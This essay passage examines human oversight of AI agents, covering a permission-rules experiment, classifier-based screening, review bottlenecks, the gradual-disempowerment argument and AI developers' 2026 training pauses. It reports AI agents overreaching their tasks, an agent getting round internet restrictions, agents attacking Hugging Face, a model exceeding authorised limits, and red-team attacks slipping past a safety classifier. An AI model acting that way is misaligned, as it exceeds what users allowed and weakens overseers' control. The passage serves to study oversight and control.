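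Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested how well people do this. In the experiment, 113 participants who did not work in software each supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, involving emails, an airport trip and tidying up afterwards. The assigned tasks required 11 actions. The other 7 were *overreach*, meaning they went beyond the tasks, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

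One group approved or refused every action. In another group, a model let some actions through and sent the rest to the participant. Members of the last group set their own rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and accessing private information.

| | Approved every action | Model screened actions | Wrote their own rules |
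|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach stopped | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Average number of prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average time spent, in seconds | 142 | 120 | 129 |
| Overreach approved when the agent asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

After adjustment, people who wrote rules stopped 20.1 percentage points less overreach than people who approved every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also stopped less than the group with the screening model, but that difference was not reliable after correcting for multiple comparisons.

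The rules had so little effect because participants set 114 of the 140 to "ask", which postponed the decision until the agent reached the action. They then approved two-thirds of the overreach they saw. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group, participants explicitly approved 133, and the other 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule.

Rules that decided an action without asking the participant blocked 31 of the 46 overreach actions they covered (67%), whereas participants refused only 33% of the overreach they were asked about. The rules may not explain the whole difference, because people who wrote "never" may have been more cautious to begin with. "Never" rules also blocked 11 actions that the tasks required. For private information, "never" would have blocked no required actions, because every action of that kind that day was overreach, but only 10 of the 35 participants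 chose it.

Yan could not establish why people who had written rules approved more overreach. They may have assumed that their rules had already dealt with the danger. People in all three groups reported a high sense of control, so their own impressions would not have revealed the difference.

The experiment lasted about 11 minutes and put nobody's money or messages at risk. Yan also assigned some later participants directly to the rule-writing group, although the result was similar among those assigned at random. Overreach is also not always a mistake. When the agent asked 31 rule-writers about phoning the airport to confirm a flight, all of them said yes, and they may simply have thought it was a good idea.

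Even so, the result counts against the view that people will keep control as long as they move from overseeing single actions to setting the rules behind them. People gain influence from a rule only if they let it determine some decisions, and most of these participants preferred not to.

Experienced users of coding agents often use rules to make decisions in advance, but these rules mostly give the agent broad permission to act. By June 2026, according to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let it run certain commands without asking. About 5% allowed any command, and another 43% had rules broad enough to have nearly the same effect. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

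Auto mode suspends the broadest of these rules so that commands can't skip the classifier. This is probably safer, but it also means that Anthropic's software determines which of the user's rules apply. Users can still add their own bans, which the agent can't bypass in auto mode even if someone asks it to.

Narrower rules might avoid both problems. Yan suggests that after someone has repeatedly approved messages to the same person, the software could propose a rule allowing those messages and keep asking about new recipients. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or a deadline instead of a preference, so the user would have to consider the proposed rule carefully, and that adds another approval request. An enforced limit on totals, which Knight lacked, would also help. The charity's cap of 50 emails an hour would limit the damage from a mistake in the mailing,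 whatever its cause.

### When software selects what people review

An organisation's agents may take far more actions than its staff can review. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this "oversight saturation" and warns that it can exist long before any failure gets past the reviewers. A common remedy is to have software identify the risky actions and send only those to people.

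Suppose a company's agents take 10,000 actions a day and four reviewers each work eight hours. If the reviewers check every action, they have about 11.5 seconds for each. If software selects 200 actions for review, they have 9.6 minutes for each.

Suppose the selected actions include 90 of the 100 bad ones, and the reviewers stop 80% of the bad actions they see:

share of bad actions stopped = 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.72

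Without the software, the reviewers would have to stop 72% of all bad actions to do as well, spending 11.5 seconds on each action. Anthropic's testers stopped 13.6%, so the selection is probably a large improvement. But the reviewers have no influence over the other 9,800 actions. If the software changed and selected only half of the bad actions, the share stopped would fall to 40%. The reviewers would still stop 80% of the bad actions that reached them, and they could not tell from their own work that anything had changed.

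The 80% may also be too high. In Yan's experiment, the screening model passed all 7 overreach actions to the participants and only 3 others, so they had few routine actions to tire them. They still approved 46% of the overreach. They spent an average of 12 seconds on each prompt, compared with 8 seconds for people who approved everything, so reviewers given 9.6 minutes for an action may not use that time.

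Auto mode goes further than this example because the classifier usually makes both the selection and the decision. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to asking the user. Like Bainbridge's operators, the user then has to handle the rare, difficult cases.

Someone therefore has to check for bad actions that the selector misses. The company's reviewers could spend 20 of their 200 daily reviews on a random sample of the 9,800 actions it didn't select. If the selector works as planned, 10 of those actions are bad, so the sample would include one about every 49 days. If the selector caught only half of the bad actions, one would turn up about every 10 days. The sample would eventually reveal a serious failure, but a small decline could go unnoticed for months.

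Planting known bad actions is quicker, since testers can count the same day how many the software selects. Somebody must still look at the results. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a statement of research priorities with more than 100 contributors, notes that leading developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI, which may make it hard for people to verify the oversight.

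Apollo Research tested auto mode in this way by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding work. According to Anthropic, the classifier missed 12% of the attacks at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. The attacks were a harsher test than ordinary use, so neither figure measures everyday performance. But in two weeks, a few people at two companies changed which actions the software would block for all its users. No user could have had a comparable effect by answering prompts.

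## Whether influence lasts under competition

Suppose two companies offer the same service through similar networks, but only one pays people to check and change what its network does. If the other company is faster or cheaper, it may take the first company's customers. The reviewers then lose their influence, however well they did their job. How long people keep their influence therefore depends partly on how much it costs to keep them in the network and who pays for it.

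### The cost of a slow human step

Suppose an engineering firm needs 100 hours to design a part for a bridge. Software does 95 hours of the work, and an engineer spends 5 hours checking it. If the software becomes 100 times faster, its work takes 0.95 hours and the whole job takes 5.95. The engineer's check still takes 5 hours, but it now makes up 84% of the total.

| Speed-up of the software | Total hours | Engineer's share | Speed gained by dropping the check |
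|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 5% | 1.05 times |
| 10 times | 14.5 | 34% | 1.5 times |
| 100 times | 5.95 | 84% | 6.3 times |
| 1,000 times | 5.1 | 98% | 54 times |

The total comes from a simple formula:

total time = human hours + machine hours / speed-up

This is a form of Amdahl's law, which computer scientists use to calculate how much the slowest part of a process limits the whole. With the engineer's check, the job can never take less than 5 hours, so even infinitely fast software could make it only 20 times faster.

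AI companies describe something similar in their own work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, warned that human review would become the bottleneck if people could not read code as fast as Claude wrote it. The Decoder reports that review has already become the bottleneck at Anthropic. OpenAI expects the tasks hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' effort and slow progress.

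According to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*, an internal Anthropic study from October found that the company's agents spend about 80% of their session time waiting for a person. Removing every wait would make those sessions up to five times faster. According to a Russian summary of the study, *Anthropic сократила джуниор-специалистов среди технических сотрудников с 27% до 9%* (2026), reading everything Claude produced in interactive sessions could take more than half the working week in some teams.

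Waiting isn't always expensive, though. An idle agent costs little, and the person it is waiting for may be directing five other agents. The bridge firm could also have five engineers share the check, which would cut the delay to an hour but leave wages the same. Or it could check one design in ten, which would cut the average job to 1.45 hours but leave the rest unchecked.

The firm also has a reason to keep the check if it prevents expensive mistakes. Suppose the check costs $1,000, including the delay, and finds a fault in one design out of 100 that would cost $500,000 to repair. The check saves an average of $5,000 in repairs per design. But if the city pays for the repairs, the firm saves $1,000 by dropping the check. A rival that drops it can offer a lower price, and a firm that keeps it may lose its contracts long before any bridge needs repair.

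### Human-computer chess teams

Chess provides a long record of what happens to human contributions as machines improve. In 1998, a year after losing to IBM's Deep Blue, the world champion Garry Kasparov played Veselin Topalov in a match where each could consult a computer. From 2005, online "freestyle" tournaments allowed any combination of players and programs.

Two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won the first of these events with three computers. They beat teams that included grandmasters, and Hydra, a supercomputer built for chess, did not reach the final. Kasparov credited their method of working with the machines. Cramton and Stephen knew which positions to examine more deeply and what to do when their programs disagreed.

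In a 2014 freestyle chess event, human-computer teams won 53 games and programs playing alone won 42. In a 2017 event, a program playing alone came first and the best team with a human member came third. The shift toward programs playing alone is clear, but it can't be dated precisely from a few tournaments whose entrants differed in skill and equipment. Programs that learned by playing against themselves also became much better at long-term planning, where people had still been useful.

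People still play correspondence chess, in which they have days for each move and may consult chess programs. Nearly every game in recent world championship finals has ended in a draw. The players still choose the moves, but a good choice now rarely changes the result.

Chess may be a misleading guide to other networks because its goal is fixed. The rules define checkmate, so no person has to decide what the program should try to achieve. A hospital, however, has to choose between shorter waiting times and longer appointments, and a faster computer doesn't settle which its patients should have.

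Still, competition can push an organisation towards a fixed goal. A company that will go bankrupt unless it cuts costs has little choice of goal. People can also make open-ended work more like chess by writing a scoring rule. An experiment that Anthropic describes tested how well a weak AI model could supervise a stronger one, and scored each approach by how much of the gap between a poor result and an ideal one it closed. Two people closed about 23% of the gap in a week. Claude agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, although their method did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rule, and the agents designed every experiment.

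Machines may also improve at choosing what to do next. Anthropic took 129 moments when its researchers had pursued an unhelpful direction and asked its models what they would have done. The judge, a Claude model that could see how each session ended, preferred the AI's suggestion in 51% of cases for the best model of November 2025 and 64% for the best model of April 2026. This suggests that people can't count on remaining better at choosing the next step, though it doesn't show that Claude has better judgement in general, because Anthropic picked moments when people had chosen badly.

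People still play chess against each other, and far more spectators watch them than watch programs. Tournament organisers protect human play by banning computer help for everyone. A bakery or a bank usually can't ban its rivals from using AI, so protecting the human role there would require a law or customers who insist on dealing with people.

### Why institutions might stop serving people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, apply the same concern to whole societies. They argue that economies, states and cultures have served people both because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and because these institutions have needed human work and cooperation. That need gave them a reason to keep people reasonably healthy, educated and willing to cooperate. It is easy to overlook because no society has ever been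 without it.

Workers receive about 60% of US national income, and consumer spending accounts for about 70% of it. Shops sell what people want because people have money, and most people have money because someone needs their work. If AI does that work instead, the income will by default go elsewhere. Companies would then have less reason to supply what former workers want, and a strike would no longer stop production.

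States have needed taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues compare a future state funded by taxes on AI companies with today's *rentier states*, which rely largely on income such as oil revenue and can give their citizens less attention. They add that police officers and soldiers can refuse orders, which limits what a government can do to its people. An automated security force would remove that limit if it always obeyed.

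Cultures have depended on people to pass them on. An ideology that destroyed its followers would usually disappear with them. If AI systems produced and spread most ideas, a harmful one could survive without human followers.

Humans can lose influence even if no machine seeks power. If a port replaces its dockworkers with automatic cranes, the dockworkers can no longer win a dispute by walking out, even though each crane does exactly what the port's managers ask. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to drive many such replacements, because companies that keep strict human oversight may lose to those that don't, and governments will fear falling behind other countries.

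They distinguish two outcomes. In the milder one, people grow richer but have less say in what the economy produces and how the state acts. In the worse one, people can't afford land, energy or food because AI-run businesses outbid them. The milder outcome might be hard to recognise because people would be getting richer.

The argument is against the second step of the hopeful view. Heylighen had already conceded that the network may come to need individual people less. Kulveit and colleagues explain how that could also weaken the votes, strikes and purchases people might have used to respond.

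### Objections to the argument

The most familiar objection is that machines have been replacing human work for two centuries, and people have found other work and become richer. Kulveit and colleagues reply that earlier machines took over narrow tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and left the thinking to people, whereas AI may compete with them at nearly all of it. This is a forecast, though, and they acknowledge that the workers' share of income has stayed near 60% for over a century, through a great deal of automation. Their argument is much weaker if customers keep paying for human carers, teachers and performers, or if AI remains poor at many jobs.

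People might also notice the change and act together to stop it. Kulveit and colleagues answer that a company that profits from replacing people can use the money to influence politicians and public opinion. They cite the tobacco industry, which spent its profits this way for decades. But many governments eventually taxed and restricted tobacco, so the example shows that resistance can be slow, not that it must fail. Once AI had taken over much of the work, though, people might not have decades to respond, or the same means of resisting.

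Other critics doubt that institutions serve only those they need. Democracies pay pensions to people who will never work again, and Norway stayed democratic after it found oil. These are good counterexamples to a strict version of the claim, but pensioners vote alongside workers who expect to grow old, and Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and still depended on its workers afterward. Neither case shows what would happen if nearly everyone's work stopped mattering at the same time.

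A government could tax AI companies and give every citizen an income. Kulveit and colleagues agree that redistribution or share ownership might keep people comfortable, but they think it would shift the problem to the state. Citizens would rely for their whole income on a state that no longer needed their taxes. Owning shares outright would be safer, but they would still need courts and police to enforce their ownership.

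The strongest objection is that if AI systems did what people wanted, everyone could have an adviser that warned them when they were losing influence and helped them organise. Kulveit and colleagues reply that each system can follow its instructions while society as a whole drifts away from what people want. An honest adviser to the bridge firm might correctly recommend dropping the engineer's check because a rival already has. To keep the check, the firm needs an agreement that also binds its rivals, and advice alone doesn't create one. But capable advisers might make such agreements easier to negotiate and monitor, so the dispute remains open.

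*Gradual Disempowerment* explains how human influence could decline and gives historical comparisons, but it doesn't measure the rate of decline. To detect a decline, Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking figures such as the share of major company decisions that AI systems make. One company has begun to publish similar data on its own research.

### What Anthropic reports about its own research

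Anthropic rates its AI research and development on a scale devised by the research organisation Epoch AI. The scale runs from 0, where AI takes no part, to 5, where it works without human involvement. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes level 3 as AI that "collaborates", doing large pieces of work under close direction, and level 4 as AI that "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

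Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that Claude led 26% of this work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at level 3 or above, and none of the work Anthropic measured was at level 5. About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform.

These figures are self-reported. Anthropic based the index on Slack messages and other internal records, and its own models did the rating. A model might rate Claude's contribution too highly, or miss human decisions that nobody wrote down. The company also has reasons to want both a high figure, which impresses investors, and a low one, which reassures the public.

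Even if the 26% figure is accurate, it measures who does the work, not who influences the result. A researcher who gives one instruction and can reject the outcome may have a lot of influence over a task that Claude leads. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), an analysis of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, found that people typically made most of the decisions about what to do, while Claude made most of those about how to do it.

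People see very few of the individual actions, however. Software checks every action before it runs, and in August it blocked about 21,000 out of more than a billion, or one in 47,000. A second system flags around 100,000 records of agents' work a week for further review, and about 50 of those, or one in 2,000, reach a person. The software therefore largely determines what people find out about.

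METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides a partial outside check. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, interviewed staff, examined internal data, and concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's range, from 1.3 to 3 times, and its very uncertain estimate that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said publishing it could help other companies speed up.

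METR found that researchers remain in control and use AI mainly as an assistant, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Staff who used the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered this very weak evidence, but it is compatible with a company that is only twice as fast. If AI made 55% of the work 12 times faster and left the other 45% unchanged, the whole would take about half as long. That 45% would include both human judgement and waiting for computers.

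Anthropic has since said it expects more acceleration. In a 10 November filing, it announced it had met its own safety threshold for AI that doubles the pace of progress. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, notes that the company based this announcement on the models it expects to build, not on its observations of current ones.

### The pauses of 2026

While AI was doing more of the work, people at the same companies repeatedly stopped it.

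| Date in 2026 | Decision |
|---|---|
| August | OpenAI pauses some training of its latest models for two weeks and keeps its largest planned run on hold until 28 August |
| August | Anthropic says it has halted outside cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks |
| September | OpenAI pauses other training and tool use by its most capable models after an agent gets round its internet restrictions |
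| September | OpenAI shelves the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests |
| November | Anthropic says it has delayed the next model's main training run by at least six weeks |

The August and September entries come from the companies' own announcements, except the shelved release, which Reuters reported, citing the *Wall Street Journal*. In *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, Ghaffary links OpenAI's first pause to its agents' attack on Hugging Face.

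These decisions are good evidence that humans have real influence over whether a system runs at all, the highest of the three levels. OpenAI's managers could stop training even though agents were taking far more actions than anyone could read.

But several of the pauses followed serious failures that people had not prevented. In the case of the break-in, managers controlled only the response. By contrast, Anthropic says no incident caused it to move the start of training from November to January. It did so to improve the model's security and alignment, and says it will wait longer if it isn't satisfied. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Anthropic has also put the general release of new frontier models on hold until it gets better at detecting misuse.

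According to The State of AI's summary, Anthropic declined in June to commit to stopping alone, arguing that this would change little except who led. The November delay goes further than that position, but six weeks is much less than an open-ended stop.

Outsiders can't verify much of this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date, and that Anthropic decides when its preparations are good enough. In its October share prospectus, where a false statement could have legal consequences, the company had already told investors about a delay of more than a month. That disclosure makes it likely that the company postponed something, but not that the postponement made the model safer.

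A company's influence over its own training run is also much greater than its influence over AI development as a whole. If rivals continue at the same pace, a pause by the leading company delays the most advanced AI by a limited amount:

delay = the shorter of the pause and the company's lead

If a company with a two-week lead pauses for six weeks, it delays the frontier by two weeks. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Google released four new frontier models between mid-October and 18 November.

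### Why people could stop, and what may change

Each company could stop quickly because it owned the models, ran them on computers it controlled, and needed only a few managers to give the order. Nobody could give such an order for a network spread across thousands of companies and home computers, or for a model that anyone has been free to download. Heylighen's global brain, which no person or organisation controls, would be the hardest to stop.

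The managers also had to know that something was wrong. OpenAI took nine days to link its agents to the Hugging Face attack, and such problems may become harder to notice as software does more of the monitoring. Human influence also depends on having enough people who understand the work. Junior staff made up 27% of Anthropic's technical hires in January 2025 and 9% in June 2026. The October study doesn't show that AI caused this, since the company was growing and changing in other ways. But if the pattern lasts and spreads, fewer people will learn the work by doing it, on top of any loss of skill among those who already know it.

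The pauses also caused little disruption, since customers could keep using existing products and Anthropic released new ones in September and November. An owner would hesitate longer to switch off a system that hospitals and banks depended on, because doing so would cause immediate harm. A company would also hesitate longer if it expected to lose its market while it waited. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that safety measures could slow it down relative to competitors, and it has had public shareholders since 19 November. They didn't obviously object to the delay, since the share price rose about 7% on the morning of the announcement, but index funds were due to buy the shares that day anyway.

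Competition can also reward caution. In his November essay, which thezvi discusses in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei says that when recruits tell other companies they chose Anthropic for a responsible practice, those companies become more interested in that practice. This incentive helps only with practices that recruits or customers can see and care about. A company could advertise a human reviewer without giving that reviewer any influence.

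A joint stop would remove the disadvantage of stopping alone, but each participant would want proof that the others had stopped. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, explain how arms control solved a similar problem. A treaty banned one of two Soviet missiles that looked identical from outside, so inspectors used a detector to tell them apart by the neutrons they emitted. Nobody has an equivalent instrument for telling whether an AI system will cause harm. Checking that training has stopped at a large data centre may be easier than checking that a model is safe, but a company could move the training elsewhere.

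In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) doubt that voluntary pauses can overcome rivalry between states. They expect governments to threaten to sabotage any rival project that could dominate or endanger them. Officials of another country could then still stop a dangerous network, but the attempt might start a war. Such threats would also do little about a gradual loss of influence, because no government would have an obvious moment to act.

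According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Amodei wants the US Congress to set a minimum wait of 60 to 90 days before any leading company uses a new frontier model for research that would make future models more capable. Anthropic already waits 14 days. A law would spare any one company from having to wait while its rivals went ahead, but it would not bind foreign companies, and President Trump has rejected new rules. Brivael Le Pogam, the co-founder of an AI video company, objects that such a law would give officials great unchecked power and let the largest companies shape the rules.

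A fixed wait also sets work back further as development speeds up, just as the engineer's 5 hours did. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic finished training three unreleased models in July, in August or September, and in September or October, so they came roughly one or two months apart. At that pace, a 14-day wait would keep each model out of use for part of the time before the next was finished, and a 90-day wait would last longer than that whole period. Companies would therefore have the most to gain from shortening the wait when AI was improving fastest and people had the least time to study each new model.
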